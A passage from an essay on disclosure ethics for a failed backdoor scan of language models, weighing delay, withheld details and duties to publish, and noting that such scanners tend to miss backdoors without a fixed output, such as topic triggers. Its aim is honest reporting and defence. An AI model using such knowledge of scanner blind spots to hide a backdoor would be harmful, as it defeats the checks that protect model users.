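Delaying publication makes sense if someone can use the time to fix the scan, withdraw it or add another check. But during the delay, users keep overestimating how many backdoors the scan catches. Suppose a repository scans 1,000 new models a month and 5% have backdoors. At the measured sensitivity, about 32 backdoored models would pass each month, while users who expect 80% sensitivity would think only 10 did. Over three months, nearly 70 more backdoored models would pass than users expected. If nobody expects to have a fix soon, a long delay mainly prolongs that error, so the team should set a publication date when it gives private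 notice.

The team can say what kind of backdoor the scan misses, and how often, without releasing the poisoned training data or a recipe for evading the scan. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announces the company's scanner, takes roughly this approach. It explains that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss others, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It also advises using the scanner as one defence among several. Attackers can learn something from these details, but the same details help people decide whether to rely on the scanner.

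Leaving out details makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce the failure and check whether the test was run badly. The team could reduce this problem by sharing the models privately with the scanner's developers or another research group, and by stating publicly that it has withheld them.

### Three duties of different strength

People who disagree about whether a team "should publish" a failed scan may have different duties in mind: writing a full paper, leaving a record that others can find, or not misleading people in whatever the team does publish. Writing a full paper takes much more work than leaving a record.

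| Objection | Duty not to mislead | Duty to leave a findable record | Duty to write a full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak failures flood the literature | no effect | favours a short, searchable record | strong |
| A bad test discredits a sound method | requires the team to state its doubts | requires narrow claims | strong until the team has checked its test |
| Writing takes too long | no effect | weak, if the record is short | strong |
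| Disclosure helps attackers | may justify omitting details, but not implying that the scan is safe to rely on | may justify delay or private notice first | may justify delay and omitting methods |

The duty not to mislead applies to every team that publishes anything about its scan. None of the objections justifies reporting the 88% while hiding the 12 missed topic backdoors. The duty also covers earlier statements. If the team's website still says the team expects the scan to catch 80% of backdoors, the team should correct that statement, even if it publishes nothing else.

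A team has the strongest duty to leave a record when it promised an answer, or when others are likely to rely on the scan or repeat the work. An idea someone tried for an afternoon and never mentioned usually doesn't need one. A record should give the hypothesis, the models and settings, the results, and any explanations the team hasn't ruled out. It should also use words others would search for, such as "backdoor scan" and "topic trigger". If publication would be dangerous, the team can give a dated copy to its funder or another trusted organisation and publish it later.

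A team has good reason to write a full paper about a failed scan when the failure would change important decisions and the team can explain it well enough. NeurIPS asks roughly the same of a negative result. Most teams with a failed prototype have no duty to write a full paper, but a team that has accepted public money specifically to evaluate a widely used scanner may.

If the team in the constructed example has announced its test, it should post its short report now, say that the cause of the failure is still unknown, and update the report if it finds a bug. It can delay the full paper until it has worked out why the scan missed the topic backdoors, or decide not to write one. If the team ever releases the scan for others to use, it should state in the instructions that the scan flagged none of the 12 models with topic triggers.
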